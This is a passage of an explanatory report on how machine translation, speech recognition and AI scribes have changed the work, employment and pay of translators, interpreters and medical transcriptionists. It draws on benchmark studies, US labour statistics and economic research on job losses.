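# How the automation of translation and transcription has affected jobs in language services and clinical documentation

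## What do translators, medical transcriptionists and scribes do, and what can software now do?

Translators convert written text from one language into another, and interpreters do the same for speech. Many work freelance for language service companies, which sell translation or interpreting and usually subcontract much of the work. Clinical documentation is the writing of the medical record by clinicians, medical transcriptionists and medical scribes. Transcriptionists turn a clinician's recorded dictation into a written report. Scribes attend the patient visit, in the room or remotely, and write the clinician's note.

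By the 2000s, machine translation, which turns text in one language into text in another, and speech recognition, which turns speech into text, were good enough for some commercial work. Most other office workers did not encounter software that could draft their documents until after 2022. Translation and transcription therefore offer a long record of what happens when machines take on routine cognitive work, meaning office work that follows rules explicit enough to program. How much of either job ever fit that description is not obvious, because producing text is only part of the work.

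### The tasks inside each job

A translator putting a French court filing into English first has to understand the French, including any ambiguities or drafting mistakes. She writes a draft, then checks the terms, since legal words have fixed counterparts that a general dictionary may not give. Colliander (2026), in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* ("AI translates a trillion words a month"), reports that the legal translator Ariella Baltié found "le demandeur", the claimant in a lawsuit, rendered as "the requester" in an AI translation. The translator then revises her draft, first against the source and then as a piece of English. Finally, she takes responsibility to the client for any errors in the translation.

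Post-editing means correcting a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch. The translator no longer writes the first draft but still does the rest of the work, and revising is probably harder because she is checking choices she did not make.

An interpreter does much of this live, either when the speaker pauses (consecutive interpreting) or while the speaker is still talking (simultaneous interpreting). Interpreters can't go back and revise, and they have little time to look anything up. In a hospital or courtroom, they also have to judge when someone has misunderstood a question and needs to hear it again. US statistics nonetheless count interpreters and translators as one occupation, which makes it harder to use job numbers to measure the effect of translation software.

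A medical transcriptionist works from a report that the clinician has already composed and dictated. The transcriptionist listens to the dictation, types it, puts it in the required format and catches errors. In its handbook page *Medical Transcriptionists* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics also lists expanding abbreviations and jargon, entering reports into the electronic health record (the computer system that holds patients' notes, orders and results) and spotting inconsistencies or gaps that could compromise care. For example, a good transcriptionist would catch a report that refers to the left knee in one paragraph and the right knee in another.

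A scribe works from a conversation rather than from dictation. The patient may mention a cough, a holiday, a sister's diabetes and a pain that started on Tuesday, and the scribe has to choose what belongs in the note and under which heading. Those choices are much harder than the typing, so software could take over much of the transcriptionist's work long before it could be tried on the scribe's.

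### From translation memory to language models

Translation memory, which spread in the 1990s, was the first widely used aid for translators. It stores sentences that people have already translated. When a new document contains the same sentence, or one close to it, the program offers the old translation for reuse. It suits manuals and contracts that change little between versions. Agencies soon began paying less for the matching sentences, so software was lowering the price per word before machine translation worked well.

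Statistical machine translation came out of research at IBM around 1990. It used counts from large collections of translated text instead of grammar rules written by linguists. Given a source sentence f, the program searches for the target sentence e that maximises P(e) × P(f | e). P(e) measures how natural e is in the target language, and P(f | e) measures how probable f is as a translation of e. In practice, the systems translated short phrases and joined them together, so the output was often disjointed. Google launched Translate, a free service that used this method, in 2006 and released it as a phone app in 2010.

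Neural machine translation uses a single network instead of stitching together translated phrases. The network estimates the probability of each next word from the whole source sentence and the words it has already produced. Google switched to a neural system in 2016, starting with Chinese to English, and fluency improved sharply. Errors also became harder to notice, because mistranslations now read smoothly.

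Large language models, which reached the public with ChatGPT in late 2022, learn mainly from general text rather than paired sentences, and they take instructions. A user can ask for a formal tone, supply a glossary or hand over an entire web page with its code. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) report in *North Small Translate*, which describes a translation model from the AI company Cohere, that the field has almost fully moved to such models. In their own test of whether a system keeps to a supplied glossary, the Cohere model scored about 90 and Google Translate 38. Software can therefore do part of the terminology check too. The remaining part is finding the terms, judging by the title of this year's findings on terminology at the field's main conference, "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them", listed in the programme at Machine Translate's *WMT26*.

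Google Translate now handles about a trillion words a month, according to the company's own figures, reported by Colliander. Presumably, no one would have paid a translator to translate most of that text.

### How good machine translation is in late 2026

On ordinary written text in well-supported languages, the best systems now score nearly as high as a human translator in the same test. They do worse on messier material, and their errors are hard to spot. The largest recent body of evidence comes from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose organisers collect fresh texts, invite developers to translate them with their systems and have people grade the results. The 2026 round covers 23 translation directions, including English into Kazakh, Thai and Northern Sámi, with texts from news, social media and spoken video (WMT, 2026). Entries closed on 2 July, so it excludes models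 released later.

The graders mark each error as minor or major and score the passage from 0 to 100. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recomputed the results for sixteen of the directions. Human translation from scratch came first among 44 entries. Human post-editing came eighth, below six machine systems, when scores were averaged over all passages, but second when they were averaged within each document first. The rankings differ because graders saw each spoken document as a single passage, while a software document could contribute 37 passages. Averaging by document gives more weight to speech, and human translators do better against machines on speech.

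Kanojia and colleagues also entered their own system, which picked one translation per document from the output of seven models. On the same 1,363 passages, it averaged 78.0, compared with 83.7 for human translation from scratch. The gap was 14.3 points on spoken material and 3.6 on everything else, with no detectable difference on software text. Some of the trouble with speech came from the transcripts, which contained speech recognition errors, while the graders judged the translations against the original video.

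That system finished thirteenth. The six strongest systems beat it by an average of 5.9 points across all sixteen translation directions, and the human translators beat it by about the same margin. This suggests that the leading systems perform near the human average, although the two gaps are not directly comparable because human translations existed for only six directions.

Tom Kocmi, who organises the WMT task, told Slator, a language industry news service, that claims of human parity are unreliable, partly because the translators who supply the human versions work tired and under time pressure. The grading may be a bigger problem. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional translators re-grade English–Russian texts from the 2024 round without a time limit. They spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each passage and found 4.66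 errors in it, while the original graders had spent 34 seconds and found 0.65. In the re-grading, two of the 2024 systems had a lower weighted error count than the human translation. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best machines may already have passed human translators on accuracy while lagging on fluency. The study covers only one language pair and one human version, but its finding is the opposite of the usual assumption that machines write smoothly and get the meaning wrong.

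Average scores hide the errors a translator would worry about most. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples in 109 languages that a person can translate correctly but most leading models cannot. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google Translate all use the feminine Czech word for nurse when translating "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record". The best model passed roughly 40 percent of the hardest text-only examples, but this does not measure typical quality, because contributors chose sentences that machines get wrong. When the researchers told the models which pitfall to avoid, the average pass rate rose from 7 to 90 percent. When the models had to list the pitfalls themselves first, it reached only 13 percent. The models can mostly produce the right sentence, but they fail to identify what in the source needs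 care, which is more a part of understanding the text, the translator's first task, than of drafting.

Readers miss these errors too. In the same study, bilingual graders who did not know the pitfalls gave the human versions 81 and Gemini's 77. After receiving a list of the pitfalls, they gave them 91 and 68. Carol Bereuter, a medical translator in Colliander's article, describes an AI text that otherwise sounded entirely legitimate but changed the Greek letter for "micro" to "milli", a thousandfold overdose.

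Two studies suggest that human editing often improves machine output. Haemmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker (2026), in *LocQE*, had annotators compare raw machine translation with the final human-edited version in a sample of English–German commercial texts. The annotators preferred the human-edited version 61 percent of the time and the raw version 14 percent. Colliander describes a study of 119 Wikipedia articles in which editors changed 27 percent of the AI text before publication. Three in four corrections fixed errors that the AI had introduced, though only 5 or 6 percent of the errors altered the meaning. Whether a client should pay to have the other errors fixed depends on the text, and for a product listing the answer is probably no.

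Clients may be misled if they leave that decision to an automatic quality score. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, built an AI judge that ranked human post-editing first among the 2026 entries and human translation from scratch in the middle. They could not tell whether this ranking was right or whether the judge was penalising translations that depart from the source's structure. The human graders ranked translation from scratch first, which supports the second explanation.

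*The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026), from the Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL), a British professional body, says that machines can probably now cope with many languages from outside Europe, and that the number is rising. Translators used to say that machines might cope with French or German but not with Arabic or Chinese, a claim CIOL reconsidered at a strategy day in January 2026. An association of linguists has good reason to resist this conclusion, which makes the admission more persuasive. The WMT scores are consistent with it. Graders gave Kanojia and colleagues' entry 81 for Armenian and 78 for Kazakh, in the same range as Icelandic and Estonian, though different people graded each language. Support for smaller languages is still uneven, and an early version of the same entry selected Russian text for 51 of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh.

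CIOL makes no such concession for interpreting. It says all the evidence shows that AI is far from ready, especially in public services and high-stakes settings. This conclusion suits the institute's interests, and its slides cite no study. The poor machine scores on spoken material give the view some support, but they come from tests on recorded video, not live conversations between doctors and patients.

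### From dictation software to AI scribes

Clinical documentation uses two kinds of speech recognition system, which differ in who corrects the draft. With a back-end system, the clinician dictates as before, the software turns the recording into a draft, and a transcriptionist edits the draft while listening to the audio. This makes each transcriptionist faster. With a front-end system, the words appear on the clinician's screen as she speaks and she corrects them herself, so no transcriptionist is needed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cites both effects as reasons for the occupation's decline, and says that editing software drafts is now more common than typing from audio.

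Neither arrangement helped a clinician who did not want to dictate at all. That took software that could turn a conversation into a note, and large language models supplied the missing piece. An AI scribe (vendors also say "ambient documentation") records the visit and drafts the clinical note. Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, describe one such product, Abridge, as physicians use it in a network of six American hospitals:

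1. The physician starts a recording on a phone or laptop and talks with the patient as usual.
2. Speech recognition software converts the audio into a word-for-word transcript. The physician can read the transcript but cannot change it.
3. A second system drafts the note from the transcript, drawing also on earlier visit notes and the patient's diagnoses. It sorts the material under the standard headings: history of the present illness, physical exam, assessment and plan.
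4. A checking model looks for claims in the draft that the transcript does not support. It grades each by how far the transcript contradicts it and by how much clinical harm it could do. The software then rewrites the claim, deletes it or dismisses the alarm as false.
5. The physician reviews the draft. Highlighting a phrase brings up the passage of conversation behind it. She edits what she wants to change and signs the note into the electronic health record. The network keeps the recording and transcript for 30 days.

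The third step, choosing what belongs in the note, is the human scribe's main task. The checking model and the physician now split the error-checking that a transcriptionist used to do. The physician was always responsible for the record, but used to receive it after another person had read it.

Aslim and colleagues report two measures of transcript accuracy for Abridge and Google's medical speech system, using figures from Abridge's internal benchmarks. The word error rate is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words actually spoken. It is 12.7 percent for Abridge, or about one error for every eight words, and 16.6 percent for Google. Medical term recall, the share of spoken medical terms that the transcript gets right, is 97.0 percent for Abridge and 96.4 percent for Google.

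Most errors in transcribing casual talk never reach the note, so one error in eight words is less alarming for a medical document than it sounds. But neither measure singles out the errors that matter. The word error rate counts a lost "not" the same as a lost "the", and "not" is unlikely to count as a medical term. The checking model catches 97 percent of invented claims, again in internal testing, but it checks the note against the transcript, so only the physician, who was in the room, can catch a word that the speech recogniser got wrong. Physicians accept 80 to 90 percent of the generated text unchanged. This may well be because the drafts are good, but it could also be because busy physicians skim them.

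### Seven ways of using less labour

If software does in an hour what used to take a person three hours, an employer needs fewer hours of human work. It has several ways to buy fewer hours or to pay less for those it still buys.

| Method | What the employer does | Where the change shows |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff | Ends a worker's job because it no longer needs the work | Layoff counts; employment |
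| Attrition | Does not replace people who leave | Employment, with the departures down as quits or retirements |
| Reassignment | Moves the worker to other duties | Employment by occupation, if the job title changes |
| Shorter hours | Keeps the worker for fewer hours a week | Hours and weekly earnings |
| Fewer freelance commissions | Sends less work to outside contractors | Freelancers' incomes |
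| Outsourcing | Buys the work from another firm, at home or abroad | Employment by industry or by country |
| Lower pay per unit | Pays less for each word, line or report | Rates and earnings |

Layoff counts leave out other ways of cutting labor because of how governments collect them. In its monthly survey of job turnover, for example, the US government asks employers how many people on the payroll quit, how many were laid off or discharged, and how many left for other reasons. A person counts as laid off or discharged only if they were an employee and the employer ended the job. Attrition is excluded because the worker decides to leave. Reassignment, shorter hours and lower rates keep everyone on the payroll, and freelancers were never on it. Outsourcing is counted only in some cases. If a hospital dismisses its transcriptionists when a contractor takes over, the survey includes those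 dismissals. If the contractor hires the same people, or the hospital just stops recruiting, the survey shows no layoffs.

Language service companies rely on freelancers, and some medical transcriptionists are paid by the volume they produce, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so employers in both trades can lower rates instead of laying people off. If a freelance translator's main agency sends her half as many words as before and pays a fifth less for each, her income from that agency falls by 60 percent, but layoff statistics don't include her loss.

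## How has the number of these jobs changed?

The number of medical transcriptionists in the United States has fallen by 60 percent since 2004. The number of interpreters and translators rose by 80 percent between 2006 and 2025, but most of that growth came before 2016, and the count has been falling since 2023.

Both trends come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which counts each occupation in two ways. Its yearly employer survey, most recently *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), covers only people on a payroll. Its career handbook also includes the self-employed, so its numbers are larger. Anyone who compares a survey number from one year with a handbook number from another can easily mistake this difference in coverage for a change in the number of jobs.

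### Medical transcriptionists

Some careers sites that copy the handbook's text still show its older counts. For example, EdInformatics has the count for 2004, and CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for Medical Transcriptionists* has the one for 2016.

| Year | Employees only | Including self-employed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 97,260 | | BLS |
| 2002 | 99,160 | | BLS |
| 2004 | | 105,000 | EdInformatics |
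| 2005 | 90,380 | | BLS |
| 2006 | | 98,000 | BLS |
| 2008 | 86,200 | | BLS |
| 2010 | | 95,100 | BLS |
| 2016 | 54,070 | 57,400 | BLS; CareerPlanner |
| 2020 | 49,530 | | BLS |
| 2021 | 55,830 | | BLS |
| 2022 | 48,680 | | BLS |
| 2024 | | 43,900 | BLS |
| 2025 | | 42,000 | BLS |

Transcription jobs fell most steeply between 2010 and 2016, when four in ten disappeared. Hospitals account for most of the long decline. Their share of the jobs fell from 41 percent in 2006 to 11 percent in 2025, which works out to a drop from about 40,000 jobs to fewer than 5,000. Jobs in physicians' offices fell from roughly 28,000 to 16,000. The number at outside contractors barely changed. Business support firms employed 13,380 transcriptionists in 2008, and the somewhat broader category that now includes transcription companies employed about 12,600 in 2025.

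Data USA, a site that republishes government data, shows a much smaller decline, from 47,894 transcriptionists in 2014 to 44,322 in 2024. Its 2024 figure almost matches the BLS count, so the two sources differ mainly in their starting counts. Data USA uses household surveys, in which people describe their own jobs, and some transcriptionists may have called themselves typists or secretaries. The BLS figures are probably more reliable here because employers report them by occupation, but the gap between the sources makes the exact percentage decline uncertain.

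### Interpreters and translators

The trade magazine tcworld reported that the number of employed interpreters and translators grew by 171 percent between 2002 and 2012. Google Translate was free for the last six of those years. Some of the handbook counts for later years come from Slator and from Truity's careers page *Interpreter or Translator*.

| Year | Employees only | Including self-employed | Self-employed share | Source |
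|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 18,600 | | | BLS |
| 2004 | 25,410 | | | BLS |
| 2006 | | 41,000 | 22% | BLS |
| 2007 | 33,680 | | | BLS |
| 2010 | | 58,400 | 23% | BLS |
| 2011 | 47,950 | | | BLS |
| 2016 | | 68,200 | 22% | Slator |
| 2020 | 56,920 | | | BLS |
| 2021 | 52,170 | 69,400 | | BLS; Truity |
| 2023 | | 78,300 | 32% | Slator |
| 2024 | | 75,300 | | BLS |
| 2025 | | 73,900 | 28% | BLS |

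Calculated from the self-employed shares, the number of employees was about 53,200 in 2016, 2023 and 2025. On these figures, all the growth after 2016 and all the decline after 2023 happened among the self-employed, whose number rose from about 15,000 to 25,000 and then fell to 21,000.

The match is partly luck, because the BLS rounds the shares to whole percentages, so each employee figure could be off by about 400, and its self-employment figures come from a household survey that can reach only a small number of translators. Still, the pattern is consistent with a trade where clients adjust by commissioning more or less freelance work. Payroll employment stopped growing around the time Google switched to neural translation, although the counts alone can't show whether one caused the other.

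### Pay compared with other workers

Median pay in both occupations has fallen relative to that of the typical American worker, by much more for transcriptionists. The 2010 and 2025 medians come directly from the BLS. Wagedex's *Medical Transcriptionist Salary* and Slator republish the agency's figures for the years between.

| Year | Median, all workers | Interpreters and translators | Difference from all workers | Medical transcriptionists | Difference from all workers |
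|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $33,840 | $43,300 | +28% | $32,900 | −3% |
| 2016 | $37,040 | $46,120 | +25% | $35,720 | −4% |
| 2018 | $38,640 | $49,930 | +29% | $34,770 | −10% |
| 2024 | $49,500 | $59,940 | +21% | $37,550 | −24% |
| 2025 | $50,980 | $60,170 | +18% | $40,410 | −21% |

Wagedex calculates that transcriptionists' median pay fell 14.3 percent after inflation between 2015 and 2025. With the same price adjustment, interpreters' and translators' median pay has fallen about 2.5 percent since 2016, while the median for all workers has risen about 3 percent.

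Some of the transcriptionists' loss in pay came from the disappearance of hospital jobs, which pay more. In 2025 the median was $46,750 in hospitals and $33,280 in the category that includes transcription companies. This doesn't explain all of the loss, because pay within hospitals also grew more slowly than pay elsewhere. The hospital median rose 36 percent between 2010 and 2025, while the median for all American workers rose 51 percent.

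These medians exclude the self-employed, including the freelance translators among whom the recent job losses seem to have happened. They also measure rates of pay more than earnings. For jobs with an hourly wage, the BLS usually calculates annual pay by assuming 2,080 hours of work, which overstates the income of anyone who works part-time. Data USA puts transcriptionists' average earnings in 2024 at just $25,931, and part-time work is probably much of the reason.

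### What the counts miss

The employer survey is designed to describe the workforce in detail at one time, not to compare years. The May 2025 estimates combine six rounds of responses, collected between November 2022 and May 2025. For workplaces that did not respond or were never in the sample, the BLS estimates staffing from similar workplaces, typically ten. A sudden fall in employment would therefore appear late in the estimates and look gradual.

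The series also contains implausible jumps. The number of employed transcriptionists rose by 6,300 between 2020 and 2021, then fell by 7,150 the following year. Their median pay dropped from $35,270 to $30,100, then rose to $34,730. Hospitals and clinics surely did not hire thousands of lower-paid transcriptionists for only a year. The BLS introduced its current estimation method with the 2021 figures, which may explain some of these changes.

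Job counts can also miss a loss of work. A freelance translator who loses half her commissions still counts as one job until she gives up or finds another main occupation. In its handbook entry for 2006, the BLS warned that the number of interpreters and translators was "probably significantly higher" than its count because many worked only sporadically. It described most of them as working full time in the 2012 edition, but describes part-time work as common in the current one. This change in wording is consistent with people staying in the occupation on fewer hours, though it is not a measurement.

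Translators can also work from anywhere. If a Chicago agency sends a manual to a translator in Madrid, American job counts don't include her. If the agency used to send such manuals to someone in Ohio, those counts may fall even though no work was automated.

The figures also count interpreters together with translators, so growth in interpreting could hide a loss of translation jobs. The breakdown by employer doesn't clearly show this. Jobs at schools and colleges, which presumably need interpreters more than translators, fell from about 15,700 in 2016 to 11,100 in 2025. Jobs in professional and technical services, the category that includes language service companies, rose from about 20,500 to 22,200. Schools may now buy interpreting from agencies instead of employing interpreters themselves. In that case, interpreters would be taking agency jobs that translators used to hold, and the employer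 breakdown wouldn't show the loss of translation jobs either.

No long-running statistics count medical scribes separately. No federal or state body monitors them, so their number "can only be estimated", according to the careers publisher Vault. The transcriptionist count may include some scribes, because the Labor Department's occupational database, O*NET, lists "Medical Scribe" among the job titles that people in that occupation report. If it does, and clinics hired scribes while hospitals cut transcriptionists, the number of people who type up or edit dictation has fallen by more than the table suggests.

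Official statistics elsewhere are often less specific. Britain's occupational classification groups translators with authors and writers. EU labour statistics rely on the international classification, ISCO-08, which combines translators with interpreters and other linguists and has no separate group for medical transcriptionists.

### How the official forecasts turned out

The BLS projects employment in each occupation a decade ahead, formerly every two years and lately every year. Its projections for these two occupations have been poor. It forecast growth for transcriptionists through years of steep decline. For interpreters and translators, it first forecast too little growth and then too much.

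| Occupation | Period | Starting count | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcriptionists | 2006–16 | 98,000 | 112,000 (+14%) | 57,400 (−41%) |
| Transcriptionists | 2010–20 | 95,100 | 100,700 (+6%) | 49,530 employees in 2020, plus the self-employed |
| Transcriptionists | 2016–26 | 57,400 | About 55,400 (−3%) | 42,000 by 2025 (−27%) |
| Transcriptionists | 2024–34 | 43,900 | 41,800 (−5%) | 42,000 by 2025 (−4%) |
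| Interpreters and translators | 2006–16 | 41,000 | About 51,000 (+24%) | 68,200 (+66%) |
| Interpreters and translators | 2010–20 | 58,400 | 83,000 (+42%) | 69,400 in 2021 (+19%) |
| Interpreters and translators | 2016–26 | 68,200 | 80,300 (+18%) | 73,900 by 2025 (+8%) |
| Interpreters and translators | 2023–33 | 78,300 | 80,100 (+2%) | 73,900 by 2025 (−6%) |

The BLS's transcription forecasts were wrong even though it had considered the technology. In a 2001 article, it predicted rapid growth through 2008 and wrote that advances in speech recognition were "not expected to significantly reduce the need" for transcriptionists. It reasoned that an ageing population would generate more tests and procedures to document, and that software still made too many errors to do without an editor. The projection for 2006–16 repeated the phrase about speech recognition and applied it to overseas contractors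 as well. Employment ended up about 55,000 jobs below the projection.

By 2012 the BLS accepted that back-end speech recognition was making each transcriptionist "far more productive". It still projected 6 percent job growth because it expected demand for documentation to rise faster than productivity, a reasonable argument that people often make about automation. The projection turned out to be badly wrong, because medical care needed more documents but did not need more transcriptionists.

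By 2016, forecasts correctly predicted a decline, but they underestimated it. The projections from 2016 and 2018, the second of them reported by Vault, each predicted a 3 percent decline over ten years, but employment has fallen by about 3.4 percent a year since 2016. The BLS later projected a loss of 2,200 jobs between 2024 and 2034, and the count fell by 1,900 within the first year. Part of that drop could be noise, given how the agency builds its estimates.

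The projected growth rate for interpreters and translators rose from 24 percent for 2006–16 to 46 percent for 2012–22, which Splinter's *Why translation is the fastest-growing career in the country* reported at the time. The rise was interrupted by a projection of 22 percent for 2008–18, reproduced in *Interpreter jobs expected to be employment growth area* (2010) on the blog media-dis-n-dat. The rate then fell to 18 percent for 2016–26. CollegeGrad's *Interpreters and Translators*, which copies the edition that used 2021 wages, still gives 20 percent over ten years, but the projection based on data from two years later was 2 percent. The forecasts look like extrapolations of recent growth, which are useful only while the trend continues.

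How accurate the 2016–26 projection looks depends on the year in which it is checked. Steady growth from 68,200 jobs to the projected 80,300 would have meant about 76,700 in 2023. The actual count that year was 78,300, so the forecast looked slightly too low. Employment then fell for two years, and the occupation would need to add 6,400 jobs in a single year to reach 80,300 in 2026.

In its 2024–34 projections, the BLS describes one likely cause of these errors. It assumes technology will change employment at the historical pace, and its methods "are not designed to account for rapid change". It adds that displacement has typically taken longer than technologists expect. That may be true on average, but transcriptionists lost their jobs much faster than the BLS expected.

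### The projections for 2035

The BLS now projects that the number of interpreters and translators will grow by 2 percent from 2025 to 2035, to 75,400, and that the number of transcriptionists will fall by 4 percent, to 40,200. It expects total employment to grow by 3 percent.

The agency expects demand for interpreters and translators to come from a diverse population, globalisation, and the military and national security. It also expects video relay services, which let deaf people make calls through an interpreter, to create work for sign language interpreters. However, it says that AI is making translators more efficient. It rules out full automation for many of the jobs because, "in most cases", machine output does not yet match a human translator's.

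That last reason is weak for written translation. The BLS gave the same reason in 2012, without the words "in most cases", and the best systems have since come close to human translators on ordinary text. The reasons that concern interpreting are stronger, since machines still handle recorded speech much less well than text. Employment in the combined occupation could therefore grow slightly even if the number of translators falls. But the BLS has been lowering its projections, from 80,100 jobs for 2033 two editions ago to 76,600 for 2034 one edition ago.

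The agency attributes the decline in transcriptionist jobs to speech recognition. It still expects about 6,200 openings a year, all to replace people who change occupation or leave the labor force. That is about 15 percent of the workforce, enough that the occupation could shrink quickly without layoffs, though it doesn't show that employers avoided layoffs.

A 4 percent decline over ten years would be much slower than the recent decline. If employment kept falling at its average rate since 2016, about 30,000 transcriptionists would remain in 2035.

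## Has machine translation reduced the employment of translators?

Machine translation has probably reduced the employment of translators, though in the United States the best evidence up to 2023 points to fewer new jobs rather than the loss of existing ones. Losses are clearer on freelance platforms, where translators lost work after Google switched to a neural system in 2016 and again after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

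Job counts alone can't show whether machine translation has reduced the employment of translators, because other things also affect those counts. A tariff dispute can keep a manufacturer out of a foreign market, so it doesn't have its manuals translated. Courts and hospitals need more interpreters when more people arrive who speak Dari or Haitian Creole, but may hire fewer if the state cuts their funding. An agency can also move work to cheaper translators abroad.

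Researchers compare places, languages or groups of workers that machine translation affected to different degrees. Every such comparison depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the software, and most of their disagreement is about that assumption.

### Google Translate and local job growth

Llanos-Paredes and Frey, two economic historians at Oxford, published the main study of the whole occupation in 2025. They compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as an app. They measured adoption by how often people in each area searched for Google Translate. In simplified form, the comparison is:

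ΔE = α + β × ΔG + γ × X + ε

ΔE is the growth of translator employment in a local market, and ΔG is the growth of searches for Google Translate there. X stands for other local characteristics, and ε for the variation the other terms don't explain. The constant α captures anything that affected all areas equally, such as a national recession. If β is negative, translator employment grew more slowly where searches grew faster.

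Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a summary of a research lecture, reports that growth in translator jobs was about 0.7 percentage points lower for each 1 percent increase in the use of machine translation. The effect on wages seems to have been weaker. According to Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), translators' pay dipped after Google Translate first appeared, then recovered as they moved to complex work that the software could not do. Such a recovery can hide a loss of work, because average pay rises when the simplest and worst-paid work disappears.

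Llanos-Paredes and Frey also looked at job adverts outside translation, such as adverts for sales staff who speak Spanish. Demand for all five languages they examined (Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German) weakened where machine translation improved or spread. In an essay for Convoco, a German foundation, Frey adds that the declines were milder in IT and engineering. He suggests that technical jobs still need people who can handle complicated exchanges in another language.

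β could be negative even if machine translation eliminated no jobs. Where translators are scarce, people may use their phones instead, so the shortage would be causing the searches. Immigration could bias the estimate in the opposite direction, since new arrivals both use the app and need interpreters.

To deal with this, Llanos-Paredes and Frey used an instrumental variable, a third quantity that changes how much people in an area use Google Translate but has no other connection to translators' jobs. The researcher then uses only the differences in searches that this quantity predicts. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the instrument were the quality of mobile coverage in 2010. Better coverage would plausibly lead to more use of the app, but it might well affect translators in another way too, because well-connected cities also attract the companies that buy translation. In that case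 the instrument would be invalid. Researchers can use data to confirm that an instrument predicts use of the software, but they have to argue that it affects translators' jobs in no other way, because no test can fully confirm this.

When they used their instrument, Llanos-Paredes and Frey still found that translator employment did worse where Google Translate use rose. Their placebo regressions, which repeat the calculation in cases where the software should make no difference, supported the result.

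### Jobs lost and jobs never created

Frey estimates that about 28,000 fewer translator jobs emerged in the United States between 2010 and 2023 than he would have expected without widespread machine translation. These are jobs that were never created, rather than jobs that translators lost. The official count of interpreters and translators, including the self-employed, rose by about 20,000 over those years, to 78,300. If Frey is right and the official count is a fair base for his estimate, the count would have reached about 106,000 without widespread machine translation.

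Frey's estimate implies that the occupation would otherwise have grown by 4.7 percent a year instead of the actual 2.3 percent. That rate is not far-fetched, since the occupation grew by about 9 percent a year between 2006 and 2010. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics, forecasting from 2010, expected only 3.6 percent a year. At that rate, employment would have reached about 92,000 in 2023, and the shortfall would be 14,000, half of Frey's estimate. Given the agency's forecasting record, this is only a rough check, but it shows how much the estimated shortfall depends on the assumed growth rate.

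Scaling up from local comparisons to a national total adds more uncertainty because translators often work for clients in other cities. If a Seattle company starts using Google Translate and drops a freelancer in Ohio, the loss appears in Ohio, where searches for Google Translate may not have changed. This would probably make the estimated effect too small.

Slower job growth can occur without layoffs, and it mostly hurts people who would otherwise have entered the trade, such as a language graduate who ends up in marketing. It can also hurt established translators if newcomers keep arriving while the amount of work stops growing. Frey's calculation does not cover the fall in the official count since 2023.

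### Do Google searches reflect what companies do?

People in the translation industry object that Llanos-Paredes and Frey measured the wrong users. Gabriel Fairman, founder of the translation software company wxrks, says that ordinary people use Google Translate to read web pages, while large companies buy most paid translation through procurement teams and long-term contracts. In *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, Gomes also reports Fairman's points that agencies have their own pools of freelancers and rarely advertise, and that jobs missing from the United States may exist in Brazil or Vietnam.

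Fairman sells software to translators and their agencies, so he has an interest in the trade's future, but his point about buyers is serious. His point about adverts is weaker, because Llanos-Paredes and Frey's estimate for translators comes from employment data, which would include an agency's staff whether or not the agency had advertised. They used adverts to study demand for language skills in other occupations.

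The instrument only partly addresses the objection. It can correct for random noise in the search data and for reverse causation. It can also capture use by companies if whatever led local residents to adopt Google Translate had the same effect on local businesses. But it can't account for a corporation that buys all its translation centrally and replaces part of it with machine translation. Such a decision would affect translators across the country, and a comparison between areas can't detect an effect that is the same in all of them. Fairman's objection is therefore as much a reason to think the estimate is too low as too high.

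There is also evidence that professionals used the free tool at work. *Breaking the Language Barriers?* uses the gradual addition of languages to Google Translate to study American financial analysts. Their forecasts for some multinational firms became more accurate when the software could translate the relevant languages into English. Investment banks can afford translators, but their analysts seem to have used Google Translate anyway. It's unclear how often they would otherwise have paid a translator, and they might not have done so for most of what they read.

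An instrumental-variable estimate can't distinguish a job that software replaced from one that moved to a country such as Brazil or Vietnam because of the software. Machine drafts might make it easier for agencies to send editing to cheaper countries. In that case, American translators would still have lost work because of machine translation, but fewer jobs would have disappeared worldwide.

### Freelance work after Google's neural system

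Freelance platforms record individual transactions, so researchers can see the work itself instead of the number of people who call themselves translators. Google's neural system also arrived at different times for different languages. This suits a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group exposed to something with the change in a group not exposed, or not yet exposed. If Chinese translation jobs on a platform fell by 20 percent after the switch while jobs in a language still on the old system fell by 5 percent, the method would attribute the other 15 points to the neural system. (These numbers are made up.)

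*AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, by Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal, applied this method to the 2016–17 switch, using data from a large freelance platform. Human translation transactions fell both across the market and for individual translators. The same people were getting less work, so the market-wide fall was not simply a result of translators leaving the platform.

Translation work fell more for texts with analytical elements than for those with cultural or emotional ones. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives the fall in "analytic" translations as 13 to 20 percent. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, an early summary of the same research, distinguishes instead between standardised and creative jobs. Buyers were apparently more willing to use machine translation for instructions than for emotional texts such as love letters. A general slump on the platform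 would be a poor explanation for this pattern, because there is no obvious reason it would reduce analytical work more.

The comparison still depends on which languages Google upgraded first. Google presumably gave priority to languages with many users and plenty of text to train on. If demand for human translation in those languages was going to slow anyway, the estimated effect of the software would include some of that slowdown.

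The number of self-employed interpreters and translators in the United States grew until 2023 despite the loss of platform work. Either freelancers found enough other work to replace it, or more people were sharing the work that remained.

### Freelance work after ChatGPT

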